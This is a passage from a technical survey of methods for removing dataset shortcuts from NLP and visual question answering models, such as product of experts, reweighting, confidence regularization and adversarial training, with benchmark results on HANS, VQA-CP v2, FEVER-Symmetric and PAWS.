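RUBi, Cadene and colleagues' method from the earlier banana example, is a variant that multiplies scores instead of probabilities. A question-only branch produces one number per answer, and a sigmoid function maps each number to a mask value between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the main model's score for each answer by that answer's mask value before computing the loss. If the branch scores "yellow" highest, the mask value for "yellow" might be 0.8, with lower values for the other answers.

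Cadene and colleagues justify the mask with examples rather than deriving it from a probability model. Its effect depends on the sign of the score, since a small mask value lowers a positive score but raises a negative one towards zero. In their experiments, replacing the sigmoid with a function that has no upper limit lowered accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 7.09 points, and adding the two outputs instead of multiplying them lowered it even more.

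On VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised the accuracy of the RUBi paper's own system from 38.46% to 47.11%, averaged over five runs. On the ordinary VQA v2 validation data, that system's accuracy fell from 63.10% to 61.16%. RUBi also raised the accuracy of two other systems on VQA-CP v2, by 12.67 and 4.49 points. Without RUBi, the paper's own system reached 42.11% on VQA-CP v2 when the training questions were sampled so that all answers to a question type were equally frequent, which is nearly half of RUBi's gain.

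The results by answer type are a reason for caution. Accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65% on yes/no questions and from 12.81% to 20.28% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on all other questions. For "Is this person skiing", most training answers are "yes" and most test answers are "no". The ordinary network almost always answered "yes", while the RUBi network answered "no" 80% of the time. That result could come from better use of the image or from an inverted bias.

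RUBi did not transfer well to fact verification. On FEVER-Symmetric, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured 56.49% with ordinary training, 57.60% with RUBi, and 66.25% with a product of experts.

### Results on the challenge sets

The table shows the main results of Clark and colleagues, with in-distribution scores in brackets. VQA-CP v2, HANS and Adversarial SQuAD are the challenge sets described earlier. Clark and colleagues built TriviaQA-CP from a collection of trivia questions by removing all questions about places, or all questions about people, from the training data and testing only on those questions.

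| Test set | Ordinary | Product of experts | Learned-mixin | With entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 39.18 | 39.93 | 48.69 | 52.05 |
| HANS, BERT | 62.40 (84.24) | 67.92 (82.97) | 64.00 (84.29) | 66.15 (83.97) |
| HANS, recurrent network | 50.58 (78.73) | 53.69 (76.63) | 51.65 (78.05) | 53.35 (74.50) |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent | 42.54 (80.61) | 47.17 (78.63) | 42.25 (80.39) | 51.84 (75.94) |
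| TriviaQA-CP, places | 41.23 (59.27) | 44.42 (60.02) | 41.15 (61.64) | 47.77 (57.74) |
| TriviaQA-CP, people | 39.69 (55.26) | 40.58 (55.20) | 41.31 (56.08) | 44.37 (54.83) |

On VQA-CP v2, the plain product adds less than a point, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the gate and the penalty. The learned-mixin gate tends to be larger when the shortcut is more reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between its value and the bias-only model's expected accuracy. It was 5.61 for a training question asking how many animals there are, where the answer was the common "2", but 0.17 for one asking how many birds there are, where the answer was "17". With both the gate and the penalty, accuracy reaches 52.05%, far above the 41% to 42% of the adversarial methods that Clark and colleagues compare with. They report no score on ordinary VQA v2, however, so we can't tell from the table whether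 the gain comes with lower accuracy there.

The methods rank differently on HANS. With BERT, the plain product beats both versions of learned-mixin, and simple reweighting beats all three with 69.19%, though it loses 0.7 points on MNLI. Clark and colleagues saw results vary widely between runs and suspect that the more complicated ensembles made the instability worse. The recurrent network stays within four points of 50%, the score expected from guessing.

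The entropy penalty gives the best AddSent score, bringing the gain to 9.3 points, but it lowers the score on ordinary SQuAD by 4.7 points. That result depends on the TF-IDF model tailored to the distractors. With the general one, the AddSent score is 48.30 and the loss on SQuAD rises to 6.5 points. The losses are much smaller on TriviaQA-CP.

He et al. report HANS results separately for each label, using F1, which combines the share of a label's pairs that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. With a bias-only model built on word overlap and negation, DRiFt raised BERT's F1 on non-entailed pairs from 7.8 to 70.9 where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, from 0.4 to 41.2 where it repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 11.9 to 61.0 where it repeats a complete clause or phrase. F1 on entailed pairs also rose, so BERT had not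 simply switched to answering "non-entailment". MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

A hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap, because its input doesn't include the premise. Yet when one was used as the bias-only model, F1 on the rearranged pairs rose even higher, to 79.8, and MNLI accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. At least part of the F1 gain must therefore come from something other than removing the overlap shortcut.

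### Calibration of the bias-only model

In the opening example, the gradients balanced because the bias-only model's 0.8 matched how often the shortcut was right. Suppose instead that the bias-only model gives the first class 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, while the shortcut is still right in only 80% of examples. The average gradient on the first score is then 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, so training lowers that score until the main model gives the first class 18% and the others 41% each. The main model has then learned to treat the shortcut as evidence against the first class. If the bias-only model gives the first class only 0.7, the main model ends up giving it 46% and has learned part of the shortcut.

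Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that the best main model under a product of experts has probabilities proportional to the true probability of each label given the whole input, divided by the bias-only model's probability for that label. Any error in the bias-only model's probabilities therefore carries over to the main model. The bias-only model needs to be well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Accuracy alone doesn't ensure this, because a model can have the right accuracy and still be overconfident or underconfident.

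They prove that when there are two equally frequent labels, any increase in calibration error beyond a threshold lowers the share of examples on which the debiased model gives the answer that the task features support. The threshold is lower when the correct label is uncertain, as it often is in natural language inference, where people disagree about the labels of many sentence pairs.

Debiasing changes the ideal answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the whole input justifies. Suppose there are two labels, and the whole input makes one of them 70% likely while the bias-only model gives it 90%. Dividing the first probability by the second yields 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for this label and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for the other, so the main model picks the less likely label. If the bias-only model had given 60% instead, the main model would have picked the more likely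 one. An overconfident bias-only model can therefore hurt accuracy both in and out of distribution.

Xiong and colleagues found a calibration error of 9.83 percentage points in a word-overlap model like that of Clark and colleagues, and 7.11 in a claim-only model for fact verification. They corrected these models' probabilities before training the main model, and tested two ways of doing so. Temperature scaling divides all scores by a single number, which changes the confidence but never the predicted label. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear transformation to the log probabilities, and it reduced the two errors to 4.47 and 1.73.

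| Product of experts with BERT | HANS | MNLI | FEVER-Symmetric, first release | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 68.1 ± 3.4 | 82.8 | 62.0 ± 1.3 | 84.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 69.1 ± 2.8 | 83.9 | 63.3 ± 0.9 | 82.0 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 70.7 ± 1.5 | 84.1 | 65.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 |

These are averages and standard deviations over five runs. The gain on FEVER-Symmetric is much larger than the variation between runs, but the 2.6-point gain on HANS is smaller than the uncalibrated method's standard deviation. Dirichlet calibration also made the bias-only models more accurate, so its advantage over temperature scaling may not come from calibration alone.

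The 1.3-point recovery on MNLI is consistent with the second theorem, because the word-overlap model was overconfident. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and calibrating it lowered MNLI accuracy slightly, from 83.2% to 82.7%, which is also consistent with the theorem. Accuracy stayed at 79.4% on the hard subset, which is defined using a hypothesis-only classifier. For learned-mixin, calibration reduced HANS accuracy from 65.5% to 62.7%. Xiong and colleagues explain that their theory doesn't cover this method because its gate is trainable. They also report inconsistent results for image classification.

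### How strong the bias-only model should be

Most users of these methods choose a simple bias-only model and assume it will capture the shortcut and little else. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption for the product of experts in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*. For each known bias, they collected training examples that show it and trained bias-only models of different sizes on them. These models ranged from a logistic regression or small network up to BERT-base, which was also the main model. The researchers then compared the debiased main models on a challenge set of examples whose labels go against that bias.

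The best size for the bias-only model depended on the bias. For the claim-only bias in fact verification, BERT-base worked best and raised challenge accuracy from 82.53% to 89.82%. For a bias in the evidence sentence, BERT-tiny, the smallest BERT tested, worked best and raised challenge accuracy from 88.10% to 96.03%. BERT-tiny was also best for the MNLI shortcut in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. It raised challenge accuracy from 28.60% to 45.27%, compared with 38.87% for the usual logistic regression. However, it lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.8 points, while logistic regression lowered it by 0.3. For negation in the hypothesis, a BERT-base bias-only model lowered challenge accuracy from 77.15% to 60.84%.

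Several of these differences are no larger than the variation over the three runs, so the exact rankings are uncertain. The effect of the choice of bias-only model is clearer in the combined results. With the best bias-only model for each bias, HANS accuracy rose from 63.05% to 70.58%, compared with 67.07% with logistic regression, while MNLI accuracy fell from 83.78% to 81.46%. On the first release of FEVER-Symmetric, accuracy rose from 58.34% to 69.08%, compared with 59.93% with a small network.

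In-distribution accuracy on FEVER also rose by 7 points, which is odd for a method that gives up a useful signal. Xiong and colleagues note that FEVER's development data has different label frequencies from its training data, so a model can improve on it just by changing how often it predicts each label. The rise is therefore weak evidence that debiasing doesn't reduce in-distribution accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues choose the size with a challenge set, and building one requires knowing the bias. Covering more biases is not a safe way to avoid this requirement. When they used a bias-only model for negation alone, HANS accuracy fell from 63.05% to 59.93%, although HANS does not test negation bias.

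Even a well-chosen bias-only model will get some examples right that the main model would have learned something useful from. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, try to keep those examples by comparing how strongly each input word influences each model's output. The loss is mostly that of the product of experts when both models rely on the same words, and mostly the ordinary loss when they rely on different ones.

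Modarressi and colleagues also reran older methods, averaging over six random seeds, and report that results from the published code often differed considerably from the published scores. Ordinary BERT scored 62.85% on HANS. The end-to-end product of experts of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues scored 63.63%, compared with 66.3% in the original paper. A product with a frozen, very small BERT as the bias-only model reached 68.04%, but MNLI accuracy fell from 84.71% to 81.10%. The new method from Modarressi and colleagues scored about the same on HANS, at 68.06%, and kept 82.81% on MNLI.

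### A 2026 study that uses the name for a weighting method

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reported that debiasing barely lowered in-distribution accuracy, from 89.30% to 89.10% on SNLI. The main model is ELECTRA-small, a pretrained language model with 14 million parameters, and the bias-only model has the same architecture but sees only the hypothesis. After debiasing, the main model agreed with the bias-only model on 45.00% of test examples, down from 49.85%.

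Despite the title, the method reweights examples rather than training a product of experts. It divides each example's loss by the bias-only model's confidence raised to the power 1.5, and never combines the two models' predictions. Confidence is the highest probability the bias-only model gives any label, correct or not. If a hypothesis contains "nobody" and the label is entailment, the bias-only model is confident and wrong, so the method gives the example a low weight, whereas a product of experts would increase its influence on training.

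The effect on agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect classifier would agree with the bias-only model exactly as often as the bias-only model is right. Mathew reports the bias-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others, so it is unclear which figure to compare with the fall in agreement to 45.00%. Mathew did not use any of the standard challenge sets. On 150 SNLI test pairs with a negation and high word overlap, accuracy was 82.7% with debiasing and 78.9% without it, a difference of about six pairs.

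## How do reweighting and confidence regularization work?

Under reweighting, the simplest of the weighting methods, the loss for one example is

−(1 − b) log p,

where *p* is the main model's probability for the correct label and *b* is the bias-only model's. Clark and colleagues used this rule as a baseline for their ensembles. When the shortcut alone gives the right answer, *b* is high and the example counts for little. When the shortcut points to the wrong answer, *b* is low and the example keeps most of its weight.

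Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalized the rule in what they call debiased focal loss,

−(1 − b)ᵞ log p.

An exponent γ of 0 gives ordinary training, and 1 gives reweighting. The default is 2. An example with b = 0.8 has a weight of 0.2 under reweighting and 0.04 at γ = 2, while an example with b = 0.1 has weights of 0.9 and 0.81. Raising γ from 1 to 2 therefore cuts the first example's weight by four fifths and the second's by only a tenth.

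Debiased focal loss is named after focal loss, a 2017 method that uses only one classifier. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) defines the focal loss weight as (1 − *p*)ᵞ, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. An example therefore loses weight once the classifier has learned it, with or without the shortcut. Debiased focal loss replaces *p* with *b*, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, so an example loses weight only if the bias-only model can solve it using the shortcut, regardless of how much the main model has learned.

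### Size and direction of the gradient

Reweighting multiplies an example's whole gradient by a weight, so it shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. A product of experts can change both the size and the direction of the gradient. The table uses the earlier example, in which the bias-only model gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the untrained main model gives each class one third.

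| Correct class | Reweighting | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (bias-aligned) | −0.13, +0.07, +0.07 | −0.03, +0.01, +0.01 | −0.20, +0.10, +0.10 |
| Second (bias-conflicting) | +0.30, −0.60, +0.30 | +0.27, −0.54, +0.27 | +0.80, −0.90, +0.10 |

On the bias-conflicting example, the weighting methods lower the scores of both wrong classes equally. The product of experts lowers the first class's score eight times as much as the third's, because its effect also depends on which wrong answer the shortcut favours. Reweighting does not use that information, which is why it had little effect on the synthetic Excluder data.

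Reweighting cancels the shortcut less exactly than a product of experts does. Suppose the first of three classes is correct in 80% of examples with the shortcut, each of the others is correct in 10%, and the main model can use only the shortcut. With a product of experts, the main model gives each class a probability of one third. With reweighting, the first class has a total weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and each of the others 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the main model gives the first class 0.16/0.34 = 47% and has learned part of the shortcut. Squaring the weights (γ = 2) changes the totals to 0.032 and 0.081, so the main model gives the first class 16% and has learned to predict against the shortcut. Balancing the three classes takes an exponent of about 1.4 here, but about 1.6 if the bias-only probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so no single value is right for every example.

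### Results on the targeted biases

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested both methods on challenge sets that target the same bias as the bias-only model. In-distribution accuracy is in brackets. InferSent is an older recurrent network that encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately.

| Test set and main model | Ordinary | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER-Symmetric, BERT | 56.49 (85.99) | 66.25 (86.46) | 64.02 (83.07) |
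| HANS, BERT | 61.88 (84.51) | 66.31 (84.19) | 69.26 (83.95) |
| SNLI hard, BERT | 80.53 (90.53) | 82.15 (90.11) | 83.01 (89.57) |
| MNLI hard, BERT | 77.55 (84.53) | 79.23 (84.85) | 78.92 (84.85) |
| SNLI hard, InferSent | 68.91 (84.24) | 73.69 (80.35) | 73.05 (73.54) |
| MNLI hard, InferSent | 56.53 (69.99) | 59.14 (65.85) | 59.05 (61.12) |

Neither method is better in every case. The HANS scores are averages over four runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 for the product of experts and 0.2 for focal loss, so the three-point difference is probably real. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried five values of γ directly on HANS. The best, γ = 3, scored 71.95% on HANS but lowered MNLI accuracy to 82.76%. A user without access to the test set could not have chosen γ this way.

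Averaged over the three kinds of HANS pairs, focal loss raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 25% to 49% and lowered it on entailed pairs from 98% to 90%. With the product of experts, the two figures were 37% and 96%. One would expect some loss on entailed pairs from an exponent that works against the shortcut. But the ordinary model answered "entailment" for nearly all the entailed pairs and three quarters of the others, so changing its answers at random would have lost more correct answers than it gained. The debiased model must therefore have become better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs.

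Focal loss cut InferSent's SNLI accuracy by almost 11 points, compared with 1 point for BERT. About a third of the SNLI test set is hard, so these scores imply that InferSent's accuracy on the easy part fell from about 92% to 74%. The product of experts kept accuracy on the easy part at about 84% and also did slightly better than focal loss on the hard part, so at least some of the accuracy lost on easy examples with focal loss was unnecessary. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that raising γ steadily lowers InferSent's SNLI accuracy, while accuracy on the hard subset rises over a wide range of values.

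Clark and colleagues found plain reweighting much less useful outside HANS. It raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.18% to 40.06%, and with the TF-IDF model tailored to the distractors it lowered the AddSent score from 42.54 to 41.55. The bias-only model for reading comprehension gives every word in a sentence the same score. In a 20-word sentence, the correct first word of the answer therefore has a probability of at most 0.05 and so a weight of at least 0.95. When nearly all the weights are close to 1, reweighting is almost the same as ordinary training.

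### Does down-weighting waste training data?

The main model loses some in-distribution accuracy because it stops using a useful cue, and it may lose more because it learns too little from the examples with low weights. At γ = 2, a thousand examples with b = 0.8 have the same total weight as about fifty with b = 0.1.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, argue that much of this loss is unnecessary. Down-weighting assumes that if the bias-only model can solve an example by a shortcut, the main model will solve it the same way. They tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER with an ordinary BERT as the main model and two bias-only models. One received only the hypothesis (MNLI) or the claim (FEVER), and the other was TinyBERT, a very small version of BERT that received the whole input.

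For every example that both models got right, Amirkhani and Pilehvar removed one word at a time and measured how much the score of the correct label changed. This gave each model a list of numbers showing how much it relied on each word. They compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow the same pattern. To check this measure, two people judged whether the models had used similar evidence on 1,000 examples. The similarity scores separated the examples with similar evidence from the others well, and Amirkhani and Pilehvar used the judgments to set a similarity threshold.

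On MNLI, the hypothesis-only model and BERT both solved 5,381 validation examples. In 1,723 (32%), the two models relied on clearly different words. The share was also about a third with TinyBERT on MNLI and with the claim-only model on FEVER, and close to half with TinyBERT on FEVER. In one MNLI contradiction, the bias-only model relied mostly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. Such differences were more common for entailed hypotheses and supported claims. On contradictions, BERT relied heavily on the same cues as the bias-only model, so Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest that the weights should also depend on the label.

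With a hypothesis-only model, the comparison covers only the words of the hypothesis, so it misses cases where BERT treats those words the same way but also uses the premise. Relying on different words also doesn't mean relying on the right ones, and Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge that the main model may be using some other bias. They did not train a debiased model that keeps the examples in question. Modarressi and colleagues later did something close to that and recovered 1.7 points on MNLI without any loss on HANS, which supports the objection.

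### Confidence regularization

A year earlier, in *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) had proposed a way to keep every example in training. Their method, confidence regularization, changes the answer the main model is trained to give rather than the weights of the examples. On an example the shortcut solves, the main model should still favour the correct label, but with less confidence.

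The method builds on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the probabilities of another, called the teacher. Here the teacher has the same architecture as the main model and first trains on the whole dataset in the ordinary way. The bias-only model then supplies *b*, its probability for the correct label, for each example. If the teacher gives class *j* the probability *tⱼ*, the new target for that class is

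sⱼ = tⱼ^(1 − b) / (t₁^(1 − b) + t₂^(1 − b) + … ).

If *b* is 0, the target equals the teacher's probabilities. As *b* approaches 1, all the classes approach the same probability. The main model then trains on the cross-entropy between the target and its own probabilities,

−(s₁ log p₁ + s₂ log p₂ + … ).

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to three classes, and the first is correct. With b = 0.8, the exponent is 0.2, and raising the probabilities to that power gives 0.979, 0.549 and 0.549. Dividing by their sum gives targets of 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. With b = 0.1, the exponent is 0.9, and the targets are 0.87, 0.065 and 0.065, almost the same as the teacher's output.

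For an untrained main model, the first of these targets produces gradients of −0.14, +0.07 and +0.07, nearly the same as reweighting does. Later in training, reweighting keeps pushing the main model towards complete certainty, though more slowly, while confidence regularization stops pushing at 47% and reverses if the model becomes more confident than that. Confidence regularization therefore penalizes a model that has learned to be certain whenever it sees the shortcut, and it does so on the examples where the shortcut works.

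The formula does not correct the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody" and the teacher answers "contradiction", but the label is entailment. Then *b* will be low, and the main model will be trained to reproduce the mistake almost unchanged. The teacher should make fewer such mistakes on these examples than on new data, because it was trained on them. An advantage of the method is that it has no setting to tune, so researchers don't need a challenge set to choose one.

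### What debiasing costs in-distribution

Utama and colleagues compared confidence regularization with a product of experts and learned-mixin. They used the same bias-only models for all three methods, with BERT as the main model, and set learned-mixin's entropy penalty to its default strength. They ran every experiment five times, but the MNLI test and MNLI hard scores come only from the median run. QQP stands for Quora Question Pairs.

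| Test data | Ordinary | Product of experts | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.1 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| MNLI, same models | 84.6 | 83.0 | Roughly unchanged | 84.7 |
| MNLI hard | 76.8 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| MNLI, same models | 84.6 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 84.1 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, first release | 57.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, second release | 64.4 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
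| FEVER, same models | 85.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 96.9 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 91.0 |
| PAWS, other pairs | 9.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 19.8 |
| QQP, paraphrases | 88.4 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QQP, other pairs | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 91.5 |

The best argument for the method is that it matches the product of experts on HANS without losing any MNLI accuracy. The product of experts lost 1.6 points on MNLI, so the gain on HANS did not require that loss. Utama and colleagues traced the loss mainly to the examples that the bias-only model solves. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored MNLI accuracy but also brought back the original poor HANS score.

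However, distillation alone accounts for 3.3 of the 8 points gained on HANS. In an ablation, a main model that learned from the teacher's unscaled probabilities, with no information about the bias, reached 64.4%. Reweighting each example by the scaled probability of its correct label, without distillation, reached 65.3%.

A model can also give up the shortcut that HANS targets with little loss of accuracy on MNLI, because so few MNLI pairs have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. Cues in the hypothesis are useful on far more of MNLI, so the trade-off returns when a model gives them up. Confidence regularization lost less on MNLI than the product of experts (0.5 points against 1.8), but it also gained less on the hard subset (1.5 against 3.0). Learned-mixin did worse than the product of experts on both.

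Paraphrase detection is the hardest case. Word overlap alone correctly labels almost 80% of the QQP training pairs, and the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of all pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the targets are therefore close to uniform and contain little information about the correct label. On PAWS, the average of the accuracies on the two labels rose only from 53% to 55%, compared with 60% for the product of experts, though Utama and colleagues present the result as a balance between the labels. The main model still labeled four out of five PAWS non-paraphrases as paraphrases. When the researchers added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, confidence regularization reached 77.05% on the remaining PAWS pairs and ordinary training reached 71.63%, so the method works better when the data includes enough counterexamples.

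Lowering the main model's confidence also reduced its calibration error on MNLI, from 9.0 to 5.4 percentage points. The error was 7.7 points with the product of experts and 9.9 with learned-mixin.

That comparison doesn't include reweighting by a bias-only model, but *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) does. Its bias-only model is a BERT trained on a small sample of the data. On HANS, reweighting scored 68.6%, the product of experts 68.5% and confidence regularization 67.7%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training. On MNLI, reweighting scored 81.4%, the product of experts 80.7% and confidence regularization 83.9%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training. Confidence regularization again lost the least in-distribution accuracy, though this time it did lose some.

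Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, regularize the main model's predictions in another way. They find the words that most influence an ordinary model and train a bias-only model on those words alone. They then hide the words in a second copy of each training example, more often when the bias-only model's prediction is more confident. An extra term in the loss penalizes the main model for giving the two copies different predictions. HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.5%, and PAWS accuracy rose from 33.5% to 41.8%. In the same comparison, reweighting reached 57.4% on PAWS but lowered QQP accuracy from 91.0% to 85.2%. Both methods' PAWS scores are below what a classifier would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". Li and colleagues took the reweighting figures from earlier work, so small differences between the methods mean little.

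## How do adversarial methods work, and how well do they do?

Adversarial methods try to remove the shortcut from the main model's encoding of part of the input. In natural language inference, the encoder turns the hypothesis into a vector. A small classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the label from this vector alone, while the encoder learns to produce vectors from which the adversary predicts badly. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the main model should have no shortcut left to use.

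Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, applied the idea to questions about images. Their adversary receives the encoding of the question and never the image. The training objective is

min over encoder and main classifier, max over adversary: L_main − λ L_adv,

where both losses are cross-entropies. The adversary affects only the second term, and because of the minus sign it maximizes the expression by predicting as well as it can. The encoder minimizes the expression by keeping the main loss low and the adversary's loss high. The parameter λ sets the strength of the method, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

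A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the question's vector. The main classifier combines it with the image to predict an answer, and the adversary predicts an answer from the vector alone.
2. The adversary changes its own parameters to lower its loss.
3. The gradient of the adversary's loss continues back to the vector, where a gradient reversal layer multiplies it by −λ. In the forward direction, this layer leaves the vector unchanged.
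4. The encoder adds the reversed gradient to the gradient of the main loss and changes its parameters accordingly.

RUBi also attaches a question-only branch to the encoder, but it stops the branch's gradient from reaching the encoder. Adversarial training lets the gradient through with its sign reversed. Suppose one number in the hypothesis vector is 1 when the hypothesis contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and the adversary has begun to predict contradiction when it is high. The ordinary gradient would increase the number, because the adversary would then predict contradiction more confidently and usually be right, but the reversed gradient decreases it.

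The method requires a separate encoding of the hypothesis or question. InferSent produces one, whereas BERT normally reads both sentences together. All the language inference results below come from InferSent models. Clark and colleagues also point out that these adversaries can't be directly applied to biases such as word overlap, which depend on more than one part of the input.

### Random premises

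Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derived an adversarial objective from a different training goal. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of the label *y* given the premise *P* and the hypothesis *H*. They wanted to maximize the probability of the premise given the hypothesis and the label, because a model can't do that from the hypothesis alone. By Bayes' rule,

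log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H) + log p(P | H).

They treat the last term as a constant. The first term is the ordinary training objective, and the second penalizes a label predictable from the hypothesis. Estimating the second term with a hypothesis-only classifier leads to the adversary described above.

Their second variant needs no separate adversary. For a fraction α of the training examples, it replaces the premise with one from a randomly chosen example, *P′*, and keeps the label. The new premise contains no information about that label, so the main model can predict it only from the hypothesis. The loss that the hypothesis encoder minimizes is

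−(1 − α) log p(y | P, H) + α log p(y | P′, H).

The premise encoder receives no gradient from the altered pairs. The same classifier handles real and altered pairs, because a separate, poorly trained one might miss a bias that is still in the encoding.

In this variant, the loss can penalize a correct answer, because a neutral pair often stays neutral with a random premise. The derivation also replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms. This gives an upper bound on the term that Belinkov and colleagues want to maximize, though they present it as a lower bound, so raising the replacement doesn't guarantee that the original rises. For two equally likely probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the original term is 0.69 and the replacement is 1.20.

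### Results on language inference

Belinkov and colleagues first tested both variants on an artificial task in which the premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. In training, they added the letter "c" to every entailed hypothesis. An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. Both variants reached 100% with strong enough settings, but did no better than ordinary training with weak ones.

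They then trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on twelve other test sets, seven of which are in the table. The middle columns give the change from ordinary training, and the last column gives the random-premise model's drop on SNLI itself, where ordinary training scored 84.22%.

| Test set | Ordinary | Adversary | Random premises | SNLI, random premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.64 | +1.80 | +31.11 | −8.93 |
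| ADD-ONE-RTE | 66.15 | 0.00 | +17.31 | −49.63 |
| SPR | 52.48 | +6.51 | +12.94 | −14.01 |
| FN+ | 50.87 | +1.61 | +6.16 | −0.44 |
| MNLI, matched | 45.86 | +1.38 | −2.10 | −8.93 |
| SciTail | 58.14 | −0.47 | −7.06 | −9.06 |
| SNLI hard | 68.02 | −1.75 | −12.42 | – |

The adversary improved nine of the twelve scores, mostly by less than two points, and lowered the SNLI score by about one point. Random premises improved only five, but by much more. Those large gains are hard to attribute to better inference. The model that gained 17 points on ADD-ONE-RTE scored about 35% on SNLI, no better than always guessing the most common label. The ordinary model's 25.64% on SICK, which has three labels, is below chance, so a model could improve a lot there just by changing how often it gives each answer. Belinkov and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each test set, using labelled examples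 from it, so the gains come from different models rather than from one that transfers well everywhere.

The adversary's gains partly fit the theory. On MNLI, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI did better than always guessing the most common label, but it did not on any of the other datasets examined. MNLI therefore shares SNLI's biases, and the gain there was small. The gain was largest on SPR, whose biases are very different. Stronger settings raised the gain on SICK to almost 11 points, but lowered accuracy on the hard part of SNLI by 4.2 points instead of 1.75.

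The results on SNLI hard are the strongest evidence against these methods, because a model that has stopped using hypothesis cues should do better there. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report that the adversary scored 2.6 points below ordinary training and random premises 13.3 points below, while a product of experts gained 4.8 points. These losses are slightly larger than those in the table because they are measured against the paper's own ordinarily trained InferSent, which scored 68.91%.

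Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, report accuracy on the full SNLI test set of 84.22% with ordinary training, 83.56% with the adversary and 78.30% with random premises. Since about a third of the test set is hard, accuracy on the easy part must have been about 92% with and without the adversary. Практически all of the adversary's drop in accuracy was therefore on the hard examples, the opposite of what debiasing should do. Random premises lowered accuracy by about 3 points on the easy part and 12 on the hard part. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have dropped on the hard examples because they still contain biases, or because the hypothesis encoding lost information in general.

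### Side effects in visual question answering

Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a second term to their objective that rewards a large difference in entropy between the adversary's prediction and the main model's, because the answer should be uncertain from the question alone and clear once the image is added. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, used only the adversary but introduced it gradually. They sent no reversed gradient to the encoder for the first 2,000 training steps, then increased its strength over the next 4,000.

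The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by answer type, except for the last column, which shows accuracy after training and testing on the ordinary VQA v2. The first three rows come from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, and the last three come from Grand and Belinkov, who used a different system.

| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 39.74 | 63.48 |
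| Adversary | 42.34 | 13.02 | 46.33 | 40.08 | 60.53 |
| Adversary and entropy term | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | 41.17 | 62.75 |
| Ordinary | 41.70 | 12.17 | 44.59 | 38.80 | 63.27 |
| Adversary | 59.33 | 14.01 | 30.41 | 36.33 | 48.78 |
| Adversary, introduced gradually | 59.74 | 14.78 | 40.76 | 42.33 | 51.92 |

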